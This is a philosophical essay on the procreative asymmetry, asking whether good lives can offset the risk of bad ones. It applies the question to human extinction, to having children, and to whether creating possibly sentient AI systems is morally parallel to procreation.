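McDermott's and Horton's theories disagree about the group of 100. On McDermott's theory, the person at −1 can reasonably object, because creating no one would have been better for her and would have involved no harm. On Horton's, she can't, because creating no one gives the 100 people a total of zero, compared with 9,899 if they exist. If we add Thomas's principles, these verdicts about a choice with known results also imply verdicts about the risky choice in the standard case. McDermott's theory must forbid creating the being, and Horton's must permit it.

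### Can one person's happiness answer another's complaint?

Many people will resist the claim that Eve's and Cain's happiness can justify Abel's bad life. Pummer describes a button that would create Albert, with 60 years of happiness, and Zara, with six months of suffering and no happiness. Many of us think it would be wrong to press it, even if we would gladly create one person, Amy, with 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Amy's happiness may justify her own suffering, but Zara seems to get no benefit from Albert's happiness.

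But Pummer thinks we shouldn't rule out such justifications altogether. If we did, it would be wrong to create billions of very happy people on a distant planet if one marginally miserable person would also exist as a side effect. He finds this implausibly extreme, and suggests that happiness justifies suffering more strongly within a life than between lives. Billions of very happy lives might justify even 60 years of suffering, but no number of marginally happy lives would.

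Pummer's compromise seems sensible, but it conflicts with Thomas's principles. Suppose, for example, that happiness counts at full value against bad outcomes for the same person but at only a quarter of its value against bad lives for other people. A gamble that gives one person an even chance of +10 or −5 is permissible, since the expected happiness of 5 outweighs the expected harm of 2.5. Creating one person at +10 and another at −5 is wrong, since a quarter of 10 is only 2.5, which is less than 5. Now suppose a coin decides which of the two people gets which life. Each person's chances are the same as in the gamble, but the result is the same as in the fixed pair. We can't give this case the same verdict as both, since the gamble is permissible and the fixed pair is wrong.

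Caution about bad lives doesn't create this conflict. Thomas notes that making the Expectational Asymmetry averse to risk corresponds to making the Group-Level Asymmetry averse to inequality. A rule that counts bad outcomes double in the standard case also counts bad lives double in the matching group, and it permits both. Someone who accepts the gamble but denies that some people's good lives can offset other people's bad lives has to give up a principle.

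### Giving up a principle

Someone who thinks that each person's prospects are what matter would most naturally reject Statewise Supervenience. Roberts takes this approach to a case of McMahan's, in which we could populate a distant planet with a very large number of people. It is statistically certain that most would have good lives and a smaller number bad ones. McMahan argues that the asymmetry would require us to leave the planet empty, since it counts the misery and ignores the happiness. Roberts replies that we may populate it because the gamble is good for each possible person considered separately. In her view, the happiness of some doesn't balance the misery of others. She adds that the resulting world is worse than one in which the planet stays empty, although the choice that leads to it is permissible.

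This reply depends on not knowing who will have the bad lives. In Case 10 we know that Abel will have a bad life, so the choice is not a gamble for him. Someone who reasons as Roberts does can therefore permit Case 11 and forbid Case 10.

Whether we "know who" will have the bad life depends on how we describe people. We can refer to the future inhabitants of the planet as the first person born, the second person born and so on, and then each of them has good prospects. Or we can list them from the best life to the worst, and then the last person on the list is certain to have a bad life. The facts and the probabilities are the same. Thomas makes this point by supposing that we are unsure which of Ann, Bea and Cat is Abel, in which case the tables for Cases 10 and 11 describe the same choice. He admits that this way of transforming cases is suspicious, but he cites Anna Mahtani's argument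 that there is no easy way to pick out a privileged set of descriptions. Anyone who denies Statewise Supervenience needs such a set. The problem is especially hard for people nobody has conceived yet, since we can't point to them and can only describe them.

There are also reasons to reject Statewise Supervenience that have nothing to do with procreation. Michael St. Jules, commenting on Pablo's (2019) forum post *Teruji Thomas, 'The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term'*, points out that people who care about fair chances will dislike it. Suppose that two patients, Adam and Eve, need the only available kidney. Giving it to Adam and tossing a coin for it both end with one patient who has a kidney and one who doesn't, so the principle treats the two procedures alike. Many of us think we should toss the coin, because Eve deserves a chance. This is a good reason to doubt that the principle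 is true in general, but it doesn't obviously help with Abel's case, because someone who refused to create Eve, Cain and Abel probably wouldn't change their mind on learning that a die had allotted the bad life fairly.

St. Jules also gives an egalitarian reason to reject Personwise Supervenience. Suppose one coin toss leaves Adam and Eve either both at 10 or both at 0, while another leaves one of them at 10 and the other at 0. Each person has an even chance of 10 either way, but only the second toss is sure to produce inequality. An egalitarian could say the same about Ann, Bea and Cat, and permit the tied version while forbidding Case 11. But as St. Jules observes, we would then seem to be overriding people's own interests, since neither Ann nor Bea loses anything when their luck is independent. Rejecting the principle for this reason also means preferring the arrangement in which 1,000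 bad lives come all at once.

Scale Invariance fails on theories that give extra lives less weight as the population grows. To use this against the offset, one would have to say that it is permissible to create one being with the prospects of the standard case but wrong to create 100 such beings with a shared fate. That could be true if good lives mattered less and less as their number increased while bad lives kept their full weight. Parfit argued that a view of this kind leads to what he called the Absurd Conclusion. In his example, an enormous number of future people all have an excellent quality of life, except for one unfortunate person in every ten billion. If the value of happiness in any period has an upper limit but the badness of suffering has none, the outcome is very bad if all these people live in the same century but very good if they are spread over ten billion centuries. It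 is hard to believe that the dates could matter so much. The asymmetry goes further than the view Parfit was discussing, since it gives good lives no reason-giving weight even when there are few of them, so it needs some form of offsetting from the start.

Each principle is open to doubt, but mostly because of concerns about fairness, equality and population size, which Thomas sets aside to focus on reasons of impartial beneficence. The only direct reason to permit creating the risky life but forbid creating the mixed group is the idea that we should judge a choice by each person's prospects, and that idea faces the problem about descriptions.

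### Whether humanity may continue

Refusing to let happy lives offset miserable ones has serious consequences outside thought experiments. Bader, citing Sikora (1978), *Is it wrong to prevent the existence of future generations?*, says that the happiness of happy lives must be able to neutralise the reason that a miserable life gives against adding a group. Otherwise, it would be morally problematic to add any group that included even one miserable life, no matter how many happy people it contained.

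Every future generation will contain some bad lives. Thomas imagines a future with 10²⁰ flourishing people. If even one in a million of them had a bad life instead, there would be a hundred trillion bad lives. On the Harm Minimization View, every bad life counts against letting humanity continue and no good life counts in favour, so the view implies that we should choose extinction. Meacham recognises this problem and suggests that considerations outside the theory might override this conclusion. Thomas is sympathetic to the idea that humanity's survival matters for reasons other than welfare, but he thinks it is at least unclear whether these reasons could outweigh so much harm.

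Bader tries to avoid the problem with his account of a bad life as one that is better the shorter it is. For a group, he asks whether shortening all the lives together would be better for its members collectively. If one twin would be highly miserable and the other only moderately happy, shortening both lives would be better for them collectively, so we shouldn't create them. If the happy lives in a group contain enough happiness, shortening all the lives would make things worse, and we may create the group.

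This works if we know how many people there will be. But Bader denies that we can compare populations of different sizes, and nobody knows the size of humanity's future. Suppose one possible future has a billion people and is bad on the whole, and another has two billion and is good on the whole. If a bad possibility of a given size is enough to rule out an act, any chance of one, however small, makes continuing wrong. If it isn't enough, any chance of a good future of some other size makes continuing permissible, even if disaster is nearly certain. Bader considers both results unsatisfactory. He suggests comparing how much shortening would improve the bad futures with how much it would worsen the good ones, since we can compare these differences even if we can't compare the futures themselves. In effect, this lets the good futures offset the bad.

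If we accept the offset, we may let humanity continue, but the welfare of future people still doesn't require us to. Thomas illustrates this with a choice between three policies. The status quo will probably lead to a great future, but there is a small chance of extinction and an equally small chance of a drab future, with as many people as the great one but lives that are barely worth living on average. We could replace the chance of extinction with a chance of a great future, but this would make people alive now worse off. Or we could replace the chance of the drab future with a chance of a great one, which would make them worse off by the same amount. Thomas applies four versions of his theory. All four forbid the status quo, because the drab future would contain many bad lives, and he assumes their expected badness is greater than the loss to present people. Two versions require us to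 improve the drab future. The other two permit us either to do that or to prevent extinction, so none of the four requires us to prevent extinction.

Thomas's three principles also make it harder to deny that creating good lives can justify making existing people worse off. Suppose we can leave Adam as the only person, at 10, or have Adam, Eve and Cain all at 9. The principles match this choice with one that involves only Eve, who has either a one-third chance of existing, at 10, or certain existence at 9. Roberts thinks either option is permissible in Eve's case, and Thomas finds this plausible. If that is right and the principles hold, we may also lower Adam from 10 to 9 so that Eve and Cain can exist. A theory that forbids this permits humanity to continue only if that makes existing people no worse off on average.

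## Accepting the verdict, giving good lives some weight, or dropping the asymmetry

Judging creation by expected welfare will not satisfy everyone. Some people can't believe that Eve's and Cain's happiness justifies Abel's bad life, and others can't see how a good life could make an act permissible without counting in its favour. Both groups can accept that creating the being in the standard case is wrong, change the asymmetry, or give it up.

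### A small reason that parents' interests outweigh

The mildest way to accept the verdict is to treat the reason against creating the being as pro tanto. In the standard case, this reason is so weak that almost any benefit to someone else outweighs it, perhaps even a grandparent's pleasure in a photograph. Creating the being would then be wrong only in the artificial case where doing so affects nobody else, and a defender of the asymmetry could say that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about a case so unlike any real birth.

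McMahan's objection still applies, because procreation would then need to be excused by its benefits to others. He doubts that those benefits would usually be enough if the joys in a life didn't cancel even its own pains. But if joys can cancel pains within a life, the benefits to others have a much smaller reason against procreating to outweigh, so his doubt is much weaker.

The charge that procreation is essentially selfish doesn't depend on the size of the risk. However small it is, parents can't justify it by pointing to the child's excellent prospects. Still, we often impose small risks on others for our own benefit. People who drive to a concert slightly endanger pedestrians and don't have to show that the pedestrians gain from it. Parents could defend themselves in the same way if every bad life were as mild as the one in the standard case.

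The defence gets harder as the bad life gets worse. Suppose a couple would gain 20 units between them from having a child, and the child has a 1% chance of a life at −1,000. The expected harm is 10 units, so the couple's interests outweigh it. Now suppose the couple already have a child and could gain 20 units by exposing it to a 1% chance of losing 1,000, with no possible benefit to the child. Few of us would let them do it. If we are more lenient about the birth, that is surely because the new child will probably have a good life, which is the consideration this view excludes. McMahan raises a similar problem for Christopher Belshaw, who thinks that we shouldn't start babies' lives if we consider only the babies, but that adults' interests can justify doing so. McMahan objects that Belshaw never explains how self-interest could override the reason not to inflict repeated, uncompensated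 suffering on an innocent infant.

So the pro tanto reading makes the verdict on the standard case almost harmless in practice. But in more serious cases, either parents are permitted to trade their child's welfare for their own, or the verdict starts to rule out ordinary births again.

### Benatar's asymmetry and the pinprick

David Benatar accepts much more than the verdict on the standard case. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, he restates his own asymmetry, which is a claim about what is good or bad for a person, and defends it against critics. He offers it as the best explanation of the procreative asymmetry, which is about what we have reason to do.

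| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good, even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad, because it deprives nobody |

In the right-hand column, "good" means better than the pain would have been, and "not bad" means no worse than the pleasure would have been. Never existing is therefore better than existing in the row for pain, and existing is no better than never existing in the row for pleasure. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, however much pleasure the life contains.

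This applies to every life that contains anything bad. Metz, in *Contemporary Anti-Natalism, Featuring Benatar's Better Never to Have Been*, calls the argument "extreme" because an expected pinprick would be enough for procreation to wrong the person created, regardless of the good in their life. Brown quotes Benatar's statement that a life with nothing bad in it is neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be "indifferent" between it and never existing. This makes the result stranger, because a single pinprick in a lifetime of bliss would then be enough to decide against starting that life, however much bliss were added.

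Benatar can say that the pinprick does very little harm. He grants that his asymmetry doesn't establish antinatalism by itself, since it shows that coming into existence is a harm but not how great a harm. To show that the harm is great, he relies on a separate argument that human lives are much worse than we think. Parents who somehow knew that their child would suffer only a pinprick could then appeal to their own interests to justify having the child. This makes the practical conclusion less extreme, but it remains hard to believe that the blissful life is worse for the person who lives it than no life.

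The risk of a bad life hardly matters on this view. Benatar remarks that if his asymmetry argument works, the gun in his comparison with Russian roulette is "fully loaded". Suppose the life at +100 in the standard case consists of 110 units of joy and 10 of pain. Weighted by probability, its pains come to 9.9 units. If joys cancel pains within a life, the risk of a life at −1 contributes only 0.01 units, which is 1/990 as much. Someone can accept the verdict on the standard case and still reject Benatar's asymmetry, because the verdict requires only denying that the joys of one possible life offset the badness of another.

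There is also good reason to doubt Benatar's argument. Harman (2009), in *Critical Study*, objects that whatever supports his claim about absent pain also counts against his claim about absent pleasure. If it is good for a person who never exists that her suffering doesn't occur, because it would have been bad for her, then it should be bad for her that her pleasure doesn't occur, because it would have been good for her. Benatar replies that we could consistently treat the two alike, but that we would then lose the explanation of the procreative asymmetry and of several related judgements. Harman explains differently why Benatar's asymmetry seems appealing. She thinks we have strong reasons not to cause suffering and much weaker reasons to cause good experiences. When we avoid creating a miserable child, we may mistake having acted rightly for the presence of something good.

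In *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, Piller (2022) thinks that each of Benatar's premises is true on some reading, but that no single reading supports the conclusion. Judged by the interests of someone who exists, the absence of her pain would be better for her, but the absence of her pleasure would be worse. The absence of pleasure is "not worse" only if we assume that she never exists, in which case nothing is better or worse for her, including the absence of pain. Benatar judges pain on the assumption that she exists and pleasure on the assumption that she doesn't. If we swapped the assumptions, we could prove that coming into existence is a benefit whenever the life contains something good, even if the rest is agony, and Piller sensibly rejects both arguments.

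### Giving good lives a fraction of the weight

According to the weak asymmetry, a good life does give us a reason to create it, but a weaker one than an equally bad life gives us against creating it. Let *k* be the fraction of the weight that good lives carry, somewhere between 0 and 1. As before, *p* is the probability of the bad life, *G* is the welfare of the good life, and −*B* is the welfare of the bad one. The reason for creating the being has strength *k*(1 − *p*)*G* and the reason against has strength *pB*, so creation is permissible when

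*k* ≥ *pB*/((1 − *p*)*G*).

In the standard case this is 0.01/99, or 1/9,900, so the reasons favour creating the being if good lives have a little over a hundredth of one per cent of the weight of bad ones. The required weight is higher if the bad life would be worse or more likely.

| Good life | Bad life | Chance of the bad life | Smallest *k* that permits creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −1 | 1% | 1/9,900 |
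| +100 | −100 | 1% | 1/99 |
| +100 | −100 | 10% | 1/9 |
| +100 | −5,000 | 1% | about 0.51 |

McMahan derives the weak asymmetry from the common belief that the reason not to harm people is stronger than the reason to give them equal benefits. If creating a miserable person harms them and creating a happy person benefits them, that belief implies that the two reasons differ in strength, but not that the reason to benefit disappears.

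In his more recent work, McMahan also explains why the difference should be especially large in procreation. A benefit to someone who will exist anyway is better for that person than going without it, and this strengthens the reason to provide it. Creating a happy person is good for them but not better for them, since they would otherwise never have existed, so the reason to do it is weaker. McMahan thinks this distinction makes little or no difference for harms, so the reason not to create someone who will suffer is about as strong as the reason not to inflict the same suffering on an existing person. He therefore ranks the reasons from strongest to weakest: not harming existing people, not creating people who will be harmed, benefiting existing people, and creating people who will benefit.

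McMahan also gives a case that suggests the goods in possible lives do give us reasons. A woman has a condition that would leave any child she conceived now with almost no sense of smell, and so less able to enjoy food. If she took a medicine for six weeks first, she would conceive a different child with a normal sense of smell. Most of us think she should wait, although the only predictable difference is that the second child's life would contain more good. People more readily accept this reason to create a better-off child instead of a worse-off one than a reason to create a happy child instead of nobody. McMahan finds this hard to justify, because creating nobody produces even less good than creating the worse-off child. A defender of the asymmetry can answer that the woman's reason to choose the happier child depends on her having decided to have a child.

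### The price of a small weight

The drawback of the weak asymmetry is that it implies we have a reason, however slight, to create happy people. A couple who decided against having a child who would have had a good life had some reason to have that child, even if other reasons outweighed it.

A tiny *k* would make this reason very small. If *k* is 1/5,000, the reason to create someone certain to be at +100 is only 0.02 units. The standard case still passes, because 99/5,000 is about 0.02, which is more than 0.01. But with this weight, a 1% chance of a life at −100 would make it wrong to create a being who would otherwise be at +100, so many ordinary births would still need an outside justification.

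McMahan points out that small reasons also add up. If each happy life provides some reason to create it, then we have more reason to create some number of happy people than to save the life of someone who already exists. If saving a person would give them another 50 units of welfare, counted at full weight, then at *k* = 1/5,000 that number is just over 2,500 people at +100. Reducing *k* raises the number but can't remove it. In 2009 McMahan found such implications "very difficult to believe", though perhaps not impossible. He now thinks a view of this kind is the most plausible one available.

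A risk-averse expected-welfare test can permit and forbid exactly the same gambles without this drawback. For example, giving good lives half the weight of bad ones sets the same limit on risk as counting the bad life double. But in the standard case, neither choice is wrong under the risk-averse version of the asymmetry, whereas under the weak asymmetry there is a net reason of 49.5 − 0.01 = 49.49 units to create the being, which counts against declining. McMahan notes that most people who accept such a reason recoil from calling it a duty, so declining may still be permissible, but it is no longer a matter of indifference.

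So we have to choose between the two views by asking whether there is anything to be said against someone who could create a happy being without any sacrifice and doesn't, not by asking whether the risk is acceptable. Anyone who thinks there is nothing to be said against this has no use for the weak asymmetry, since the risk-averse test already permits creation in the standard case. But that test requires an explanation of why good outcomes can offset bad ones without counting in favour of the act, which the weak asymmetry avoids by treating a good life as an ordinary reason.

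### Two discounts instead of one

McMahan observes that we could discount goods by one amount when they give reasons and by another when they cancel bads. Suppose that goods cancel bads at half their value but give reasons at only a tenth, and that goods in one possible life can cancel bads in another. In the standard case, 0.02 units of expected good would cancel the 0.01 units of expected bad. The remaining 98.98 units would give us a reason of about 9.9 units to create the being.

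If we keep the cancelling weight at a half and reduce the reason-giving weight to zero, the creation is still permissible and we return to the original asymmetry. If we instead remove cancelling and keep the reason-giving weight at a tenth, the creation is permissible because a reason of 9.9 units outweighs one of 0.01. The ordinary verdict on the standard case therefore requires at least one of the two weights to be above zero, but does not determine which. People who reject cancelling across outcomes, on the ground that the unlucky being gets none of the joys, have to rely on the reason-giving weight.

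Discounting the cancelling role creates a further problem if we apply the discount to the joys and pains within each life. Take a good life with 15 units of joy and 10 of pain, for a net welfare of +5. If joys cancel pains at only half their value, the joy cancels 7.5 units of pain, and the remaining 2.5 count against creating the life. Five such lives have 12.5 units against them, more than a single life with 10 units of pain and no joy, so it would be worse to create five people with good lives than one person with a bad life. Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result a "Sadistic Conclusion". McMahan admits that his view may imply something like it, though he thinks there are ways to argue that it doesn't. We can avoid it by letting joys cancel pains fully within a life and applying *k* only to the net welfare of good lives, as the table above does, so that every good life provides a reason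 to create it.

### Chappell's case against the asymmetry

In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) doesn't see accepting a reason to create happy people as a drawback. He argues that the asymmetry seems like common sense only because we confuse it with the more plausible claim that nobody has to have children.

Doing something can be good even if we are free not to do it. The welfare of the global poor matters, but we need not give them everything we can spare, because that would be too great a sacrifice to require. Chappell thinks the same is true of having children. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than donating a kidney, and then somebody has to raise the child or give it up. He extends this to people who would enjoy being parents, since a requirement can intrude on someone's body and central life projects without making them worse off. An obligation to have sex, for example,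 would be objectionable even for someone who wanted to have sex. By contrast, avoiding having a miserable child is rarely a burden, because no decent person wants one. We therefore have a duty not to create miserable children but no duty to create happy ones, even though both kinds of life matter.

Chappell tests this with a case that involves no burden. A colony of happy, flourishing people will pop into existence in a distant realm that nobody else can reach, unless you pick and eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have a good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong. If he is right, the asymmetry is false. He frames the choice as preventing lives instead of creating them so that good and bad lives can each be tested with a duty to refrain from something.

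That choice may also help his conclusion. Because the colony will appear if you do nothing, eating the apple can seem like taking something away from people who were going to exist. Suppose instead that the colony will appear only if you eat the apple. The same lives are at stake, but some people who would leave the apple alone in Chappell's version may feel no inclination to eat it in this one. If so, their intuition about his version is partly an objection to interfering.

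Benatar gives defenders of the asymmetry a better answer. Replying to a critic who also appeals to the burdens of parenthood, he says these burdens could explain why we have no duty to create happy children, but not why the children's interests seem to give us no reason to create them. It sounds odd to say that one is having a child for that child's own sake, even when the parents would find child-rearing easy. We are also rightly sad about people suffering in distant places, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited planets. No burden on us explains this, since mourning these people would not oblige anyone to have children.

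This is a serious challenge to Chappell's diagnosis, because it concerns judgements that have nothing to do with duty. But the comparison with distant suffering isn't quite fair, because it sets real people who suffer against happy people who don't exist. Our feelings about absent happiness and absent suffering are more alike, since hardly anyone rejoices that nobody is miserable on an empty planet. Similarly, McMahan argues that if a miserable person never exists, there is no one for whose sake we can feel relieved. Yet we have a strong reason not to create miserable people, so our lack of feeling for the sake of absent happy people is poor evidence that we have no reason to create them.

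We can give up the asymmetry and still give bad lives more weight than good ones. According to McMahan, if we treated them alike, failing to create a happy person would be as objectionable as creating an equally miserable one, and we would usually have more reason to create a happy person than to save a life, because a whole life generally contains more good than the remainder of one. Chappell avoids these conclusions by accepting the weak asymmetry, and he suggests a principled reason to discount good lives but not bad ones. We may give extra weight to people who will exist whatever we do, and so discount a possible person's interest in existing. But if we discounted a possible person's interest in *not* existing and then created them with a miserable life, they would be as real as anyone else, and we would predictably regret having discounted that interest.

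In the standard case, the creator has only a 1% chance of having something to regret, but ignoring that chance would be a mistake. On Chappell's approach, the creator counts the 0.01 units of expected bad in full and discounts the 99 units of expected good, perhaps heavily. With any moderate discount, the creator still has a strong reason to create the being.

### The apple with a risk attached

Adding risk to Chappell's case shows how much the risky-creation objection contributes. Suppose the colony will have 1,000 inhabitants, each with the prospects of the standard case. If the chance of a bad life counts against their existence and the chance of a good life counts for nothing, there are 10 units against letting the colony appear. You then ought to eat the apple even if you don't like apples, although doing so would prevent about 990 wonderful lives.

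In the original case, the asymmetry implied only that you may eat the apple. Many people who could accept that find it harder to believe that you must eat it. So risk makes the asymmetry look worse to people whom Chappell's own case doesn't persuade, but it doesn't give them a reason to agree with him. On the expected-welfare reply, you may eat the apple or leave it, and anyone who accepts that answer can keep the asymmetry. People who think you ought to leave the apple alone must reject the asymmetry, but they would have to reject it even if every inhabitant were certain to have a good life.

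Most defenders of the asymmetry already let the joys in a life cancel its pains, since otherwise you would have to eat the apple even if every inhabitant were certain to have a good life. The risky version raises a new problem for those who accept this cancelling only because the person who suffers the pains also has the joys. It is much less of a problem for those who already hold, drawing on Gert's distinction, that a good life can justify an act without requiring it.

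## Whether rejecting risky AI creation also condemns having children

The inhabitants of Chappell's colony are people, but the risky-creation objection would apply equally if they were AI systems whose lives could go well or badly for them. Its premises concern only the chances of good and bad lives and the reasons these chances give a creator. Yet many people who would never tell a healthy couple to remain childless think it reasonable to tell a laboratory not to build a mind that might suffer. They may hope to accept the verdict on the standard case for AI systems but reject it for children.

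### The parity argument

Suppose that a child and an AI system both have the prospects of the standard case, and that creating them affects nobody else. If the asymmetry explains why creating the AI system is wrong, it does so because the chance of a bad life counts against creating it, while the chance of a good life neither counts in favour nor offsets the risk. The same is true of the child, so creating the child would be wrong too.

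To reject risky AI creation without also condemning having children, someone would have to claim that a bad life matters less when a human lives it, or that good prospects can offset a risk only for humans. The asymmetry supports neither claim, since it concerns only what a life is like for whoever lives it.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses a similar idea to ask whether we may create emulations, software models of particular brains. He first imagines a genie making an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a high chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alter the child's personality and moods, or kill it, at any time. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world reliably acts justly, but must refuse if people there enjoy making others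 suffer. He draws the same conclusions about emulations. Our verdict on the embryo depends on what is likely to happen to it, as we should expect if parity is right.

The parity argument can be used in either direction. An antinatalist can start from the claim that building the AI system is wrong and infer that having children is wrong too. Someone who is sure that the couple may have a child can infer that the laboratory may build an AI system with the same prospects. It is doubtful that real AI systems and real children have the same prospects, and the argument doesn't show that they do.

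However, children's better prospects justify treating the two cases differently only on some theories. Suppose a child has a 1% chance of a life at −100 and an AI system has a 60% chance of one, and each will otherwise have a life at +100. The child's expected welfare is 98 and the AI system's is −20, so the expected-welfare test permits creating only the child. Their expected harms are 1 and 60, so the expected-harm rule forbids creating either. The parents' own interests might outweigh an expected harm of 1 but not 60, but they would still need a justification beyond the child's own prospects. So anyone who rejects creating the AI system because nothing in its own prospects can offset a chance of a bad life can't exempt parents just by pointing out that children face better odds.

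### Opponents of conscious AI and antinatalists who might permit it

In *Anti‐natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomanski (2021) examines three arguments against creating AI that might be conscious. He argues that the strategy behind each, if applied consistently, implies that having children is at best morally problematic.

Such a commitment might arise from the worry that, for all we know, researchers who build conscious minds will inadvertently create suffering on an enormous scale. Chomanski later attributes this worry to Sander Beckers, Thomas Metzinger and John Basl. Researchers may make engineering errors, and they may be unable to stop the suffering because they can't tell when a system has become conscious or what its experiences are like. Metzinger would ban the research, while Basl proposes milder precautions.

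This worry might rest on the principle that we must not create a being if, for all we know, it will suffer. That would condemn all parents, because every child suffers. A narrower principle would forbid creating a being whose suffering might be enormous and impossible for us to detect. Most parents would comply with that, since they can usually tell when a baby is in pain. But the principle would also permit creating an AI system whose suffering its creators could detect and relieve, even if some risk of a bad life remained. The asymmetry, by contrast, implies that any such risk makes creating the system wrong when nothing offsets it.

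Chomanski also argues that antinatalists can permit the creation of some possibly conscious AI. One way would be to find a kind of mind whose life can't go badly. No parent can guarantee that a child's welfare will stay above zero. If an engineer could guarantee this for an AI system, premise 1 of the risky-creation objection would be false of the system but still true of every child. The objection would then rule out having children but not building the AI system, which is the reverse of what most people who distinguish between the two would expect.

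Even if the AI system is unlikely to be conscious, creating it still carries some expected harm. If the chance of consciousness is only 10% in the standard case, the expected harm falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

Benatar's own asymmetry sets a stricter condition, because it counts coming into existence as a harm whenever a life contains anything bad. Deke Caiñas Gould argued in 2021 that there could be future minds, unlike ours, that are not harmed by coming into existence, and that this possibility challenges Benatar's argument. *Future minds are not a challenge to anti-natalism* (2023) rejects that conclusion. An antinatalist who follows Benatar could accept that such minds are possible and agree that creating them is permissible, and Benatar's argument would still apply to all of us.

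One can also oppose building an AI system without opposing childbirth by describing a case plainly worse than ordinary procreation. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation based on thousands of human brain scans, whom a company subjects to millions of subjective years of testing. They think the company wrongs Emma by creating her, partly because it can foresee inflicting harms far greater than those in a typical human life. They seem right that one can agree without any sympathy for antinatalism, but this doesn't conflict with parity, because it would also be wrong to create a child with Emma's prospects.

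### Harm, pure benefit and endorsement

Lang rejects the inference from AI systems to children more directly, arguing that we should accept "anti-AI-natalism" but reject antinatalism about humans. Anti-AI-natalism is the view that creating sentient AI is impermissible because of the risks imposed on the AI itself. Lang draws on Seana Shiffrin's account of when we may harm people without their consent, which is also the source of the gold cubes example that Frick discusses.

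For Shiffrin, harms are conditions such as pain, a broken limb or death, and they remain harms even if the person is better off overall. A pure benefit is an improvement that doesn't consist in removing or preventing a harm. *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism* (Singh 2018) quotes her examples, which include a supernormal memory, twenty extra IQ points and the ability to drink heavily without side effects. Shiffrin thinks none of these would justify breaking an unconscious patient's arm.

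Singh turns this into the principle that we may knowingly inflict a non-trivial harm on someone who hasn't consented only if we reasonably expect to spare them a greater harm. Procreation seems to violate this principle, because the good things in a child's life are pure benefits, like the gold.

Shiffrin stops short of antinatalism. In her view, it is wrong to have a child without undertaking to share or relieve the burdens that the child will face. Singh doubts that such an undertaking makes procreation permissible, since trying to make up for a harm later doesn't settle whether it was permissible to inflict it.

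Lang thinks Shiffrin's account fails for procreation but succeeds for sentient AI, because parents can reasonably expect their child's "subsequent and undeluded endorsement of their creation" and the creators of sentient AI can't.

Shiffrin's account suggests one reason endorsement might matter. Shiffrin thinks a harm opens a gap between a person's life and their will, which can partly or entirely close if the person chooses to undergo the harm. Nobody chooses to come into existence, but if someone later looks at their life without illusions and is glad of it, the gap is narrower.

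The gold cubes are a problem for this reasoning. Most of the islanders are surprised but happy to receive them, and the rich man could have predicted that. If expecting people to be glad were enough to justify imposing a risk on them, it would justify his flight too. Lang's distinction therefore needs support, perhaps from Frick's point that the islanders could have answered if asked. Expected endorsement might then justify a risk only when asking is impossible. That would explain why parents may do what the rich man may not, but it wouldn't separate parents from AI developers, because neither can ask in advance. The moral difference between creating children and creating AI systems would then depend entirely on how well we can predict their attitudes.

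### Whether endorsement does any work of its own

In the standard case, a being whose life is at +100 will presumably endorse its creation. If we cite its likely endorsement only as evidence that its life will probably be good, we are still appealing to the 99% chance of a good life, which cannot justify the risk if premises 2 and 3 are true. So endorsement can justify the risk only if it matters in some way that welfare doesn't.

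Pallies, in *Pessimism and Procreation*, offers an account on which it does. In Pallies's example, you are watching a meteor shower and would like your father's company, but he is ill and asleep. Waking him will make his symptoms worse, and he will also sleep through a sunrise that the two of you would have enjoyed just as much. He will be worse off overall, but you know him well enough to be sure he will be glad you woke him. Pallies thinks you may well be permitted to wake him, because your father isn't a pure egoist and it would be somewhat paternalistic to insist that his welfare matters more than what he thinks about it.

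On this account, your father's expected approval weakens your reason not to wake him but doesn't have to be a reason to wake him. Pallies contrasts this with Elizabeth Harman's view that future gladness about an act is some reason to believe one should do it. If your father would be equally glad to have slept, then on Harman's view the reasons on each side balance, and you shouldn't wake him because of the harm to his health. On Pallies's view, your father's approval of sleeping gives you no reason to let him sleep, and his approval of being awake removes most of the objection to waking him.

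This has the structure that defenders of the asymmetry need, because a possible child's approval of existing helps to make creating the child permissible without giving anyone a reason to do it. The being that gets the bad life has none of the joys that were supposed to offset its misfortune, but even at −1 it might approve of its own existence, and its own attitude would then answer the complaint.

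Someone could plausibly approve of a life that is slightly bad for them. Pallies imagines that a mix-up at birth nearly gave you to another family, with whom you would have had kinder friends and greater achievements. He thinks most of us wouldn't wish the swap had happened, because we are attached to the people and projects we actually have. He argues that if this attachment makes it reasonable to prefer your actual life to a better one, it can also make it reasonable to prefer your life to non-existence, even if non-existence would have been better for you. He makes an exception for lives that are massively worse than non-existence, but a life at −1 is only slightly worse.

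The account is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the asymmetry as philosophers usually state it. Suppose that a being is certain to have a life at −1, and that its creator has excellent grounds for expecting it to approve. By Pallies's reasoning, creating it may be permissible, but the usual asymmetry implies that its bad life is a reason against creating it, even if it would approve. Pallies accepts this. He thinks the intuition behind the asymmetry is about the difference between basically normal lives and terrible ones, and that we mistakenly equate this with the difference between lives that are good and bad for people.

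### The child who doesn't endorse

Some children will grow up to wish they had never existed. Pallies cites surveys covering 51 countries and 1.3 million people, in which most respondents were at least moderately satisfied with their lives. He also cites studies suggesting that more than 15% of American adolescents, and around 4% of adults, had seriously considered suicide within a year. He concludes that many prospective parents can still be justified in expecting their child's approval, but only if their circumstances are favourable and they are committed to raising the child well.

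But a justified expectation can turn out to be wrong. Pallies considers two accounts of what permits you to wake your father. On the first, your justified belief that he will approve is enough, so you did nothing wrong even if he is furious. On the second, you need his actual approval, so if he is furious you acted wrongly, though perhaps not irresponsibly. Pallies doesn't choose between them. The second account implies that parents can wrong a child by having it, even if they justifiably expected its endorsement.

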